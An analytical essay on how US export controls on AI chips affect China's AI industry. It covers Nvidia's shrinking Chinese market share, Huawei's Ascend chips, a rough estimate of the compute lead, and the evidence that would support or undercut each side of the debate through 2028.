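Nvidia held about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to Epoch AI. Analysts at Bernstein put its share at 66% in 2024 and think it could fall to about 8% in the coming years, Tom's Hardware reports. This further decline started after Washington halted H20 sales in April 2025. Beijing first discouraged purchases of the H20. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had since told state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips.

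Nvidia's business in China didn't recover when Washington approved H200 sales. Shipments came to less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Over the same year, Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, although Huawei can't meet demand even there. Nobody has verified the sales claim.

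This episode complicates both sides' arguments. The approvals took very little business from Huawei, which weakens the critics' claim that American sales keep China dependent. Critics can answer that the approvals came too late, because the 2025 ban had already convinced Beijing to stop depending on American chips. Supporters can't attribute all of China's 2026 shortage to the controls, because Beijing caused some of it.

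### The missing comparison

Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how Chinese AI would have developed without them. Chinese developers have less money than American ones, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than Google or Microsoft even in an open market. Bloomberg Intelligence thinks a price war among more than 1,100 language models could keep China's AI industry unprofitable until 2030.

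The 3.4 million chips that companies had applied to sell to China by May 2026 allow a rough estimate. If all had been H200s and all had arrived, China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents would have become 6.2 million. By the Institute for Progress's conversion of about 3.25 months per doubling, the American lead would shrink by

$$3.25 \times \log_2 \frac{6.2}{2.8} \approx 3.7 \text{ months}$$

This is probably too high for a single year, since applicants may have asked for more than they expected to get, and new chips take time to install and use. The conversion is also uncertain. But 3.7 months is large compared with a measured lag of four to eight months, so the controls could be having a substantial effect even though Chinese models seem close behind.

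Smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all narrow the gap that the controls would otherwise produce, so the measured gap understates what well-enforced controls could do. This doesn't mean the controls as enforced have had much effect.

Better algorithms are harder to account for. DeepSeek says V4.1 Flash needs only a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory as its predecessor for the cache that holds a conversation's intermediate results. If DeepSeek found that saving because memory was scarce, the controls helped cause it, and it would be a mistake to subtract it from the gap as an unrelated improvement. If American developers adopt the same method, the gap may not change.

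The November 2026 rule is closer to an experiment because it affects some companies much more than others. Moonshot trains mainly on rented chips overseas, while DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips. If Moonshot's releases slow down and DeepSeek's don't, the loss of rented chips would be a plausible reason. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that Asian data centres already have spare computing power, a sign that at least some Chinese tenants have left. The rule's effect is harder to isolate because American companies tightened their defences against distillation in the same months, and Z.AI's delay had begun before the rule took effect.

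### What each side should expect in 2027 and 2028

Supporters of the controls should expect the lag to grow. Models that Chinese developers start training after the February 2027 licensing deadline for overseas data centres should come out later or fall further behind. A lag of nine months or more at the end of 2027, on tests that developers haven't seen, would fit their theory. They should also expect Huawei's output to be about 2% of Nvidia's in 2027 and no more than that share in 2028.

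If Chinese models stayed four to seven months behind American ones through 2028, that would count against the supporters of the controls, provided that Washington had enforced the rental rule and distillation had become rare. It would also count against them if CXMT produced high-bandwidth memory in large volumes by 2027, because their forecasts for Huawei depend on a shortage of it. If the lag held steady only because smuggling had risen, the policy would have failed without disproving the theory behind it.

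If the critics are right, Chinese suppliers will take most of the home market and then compete abroad. Bernstein forecasts, according to Forkast, that domestic chips will meet 55% of Chinese demand in 2027 and that capacity will exceed demand in 2028. A high share of the Chinese market would prove little by itself, since Huawei would gain share in a closed market even if it made few chips. Exports would be better evidence. Huawei has no plans to sell many chips abroad now because it can't meet demand from its Chinese customers. If that is still true at the end of 2028, the warning that controls would create a global rival to Nvidia will look premature.

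High black-market prices for Nvidia chips in 2028 would also count against the critics, because buyers with a good domestic alternative wouldn't pay those prices. Critics whose prediction is about the 2030s could say 2028 is too early to judge it. They would then have to say what they expect to see in the meantime, such as Chinese developers with no ties to Huawei choosing its software when Nvidia's is available.

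DeepSeek's next model, V5, will bear on both disputes. Singh reports that the company plans to train it mainly on Ascend 950 chips in 2027. If it does, and CAISI again finds a lag of about eight months, Chinese chips will have proved good enough to keep a leading developer from falling further behind. If DeepSeek postpones V5 or returns to Nvidia for the main training run, Huawei's sales figures will have been weak evidence that it can support frontier training.
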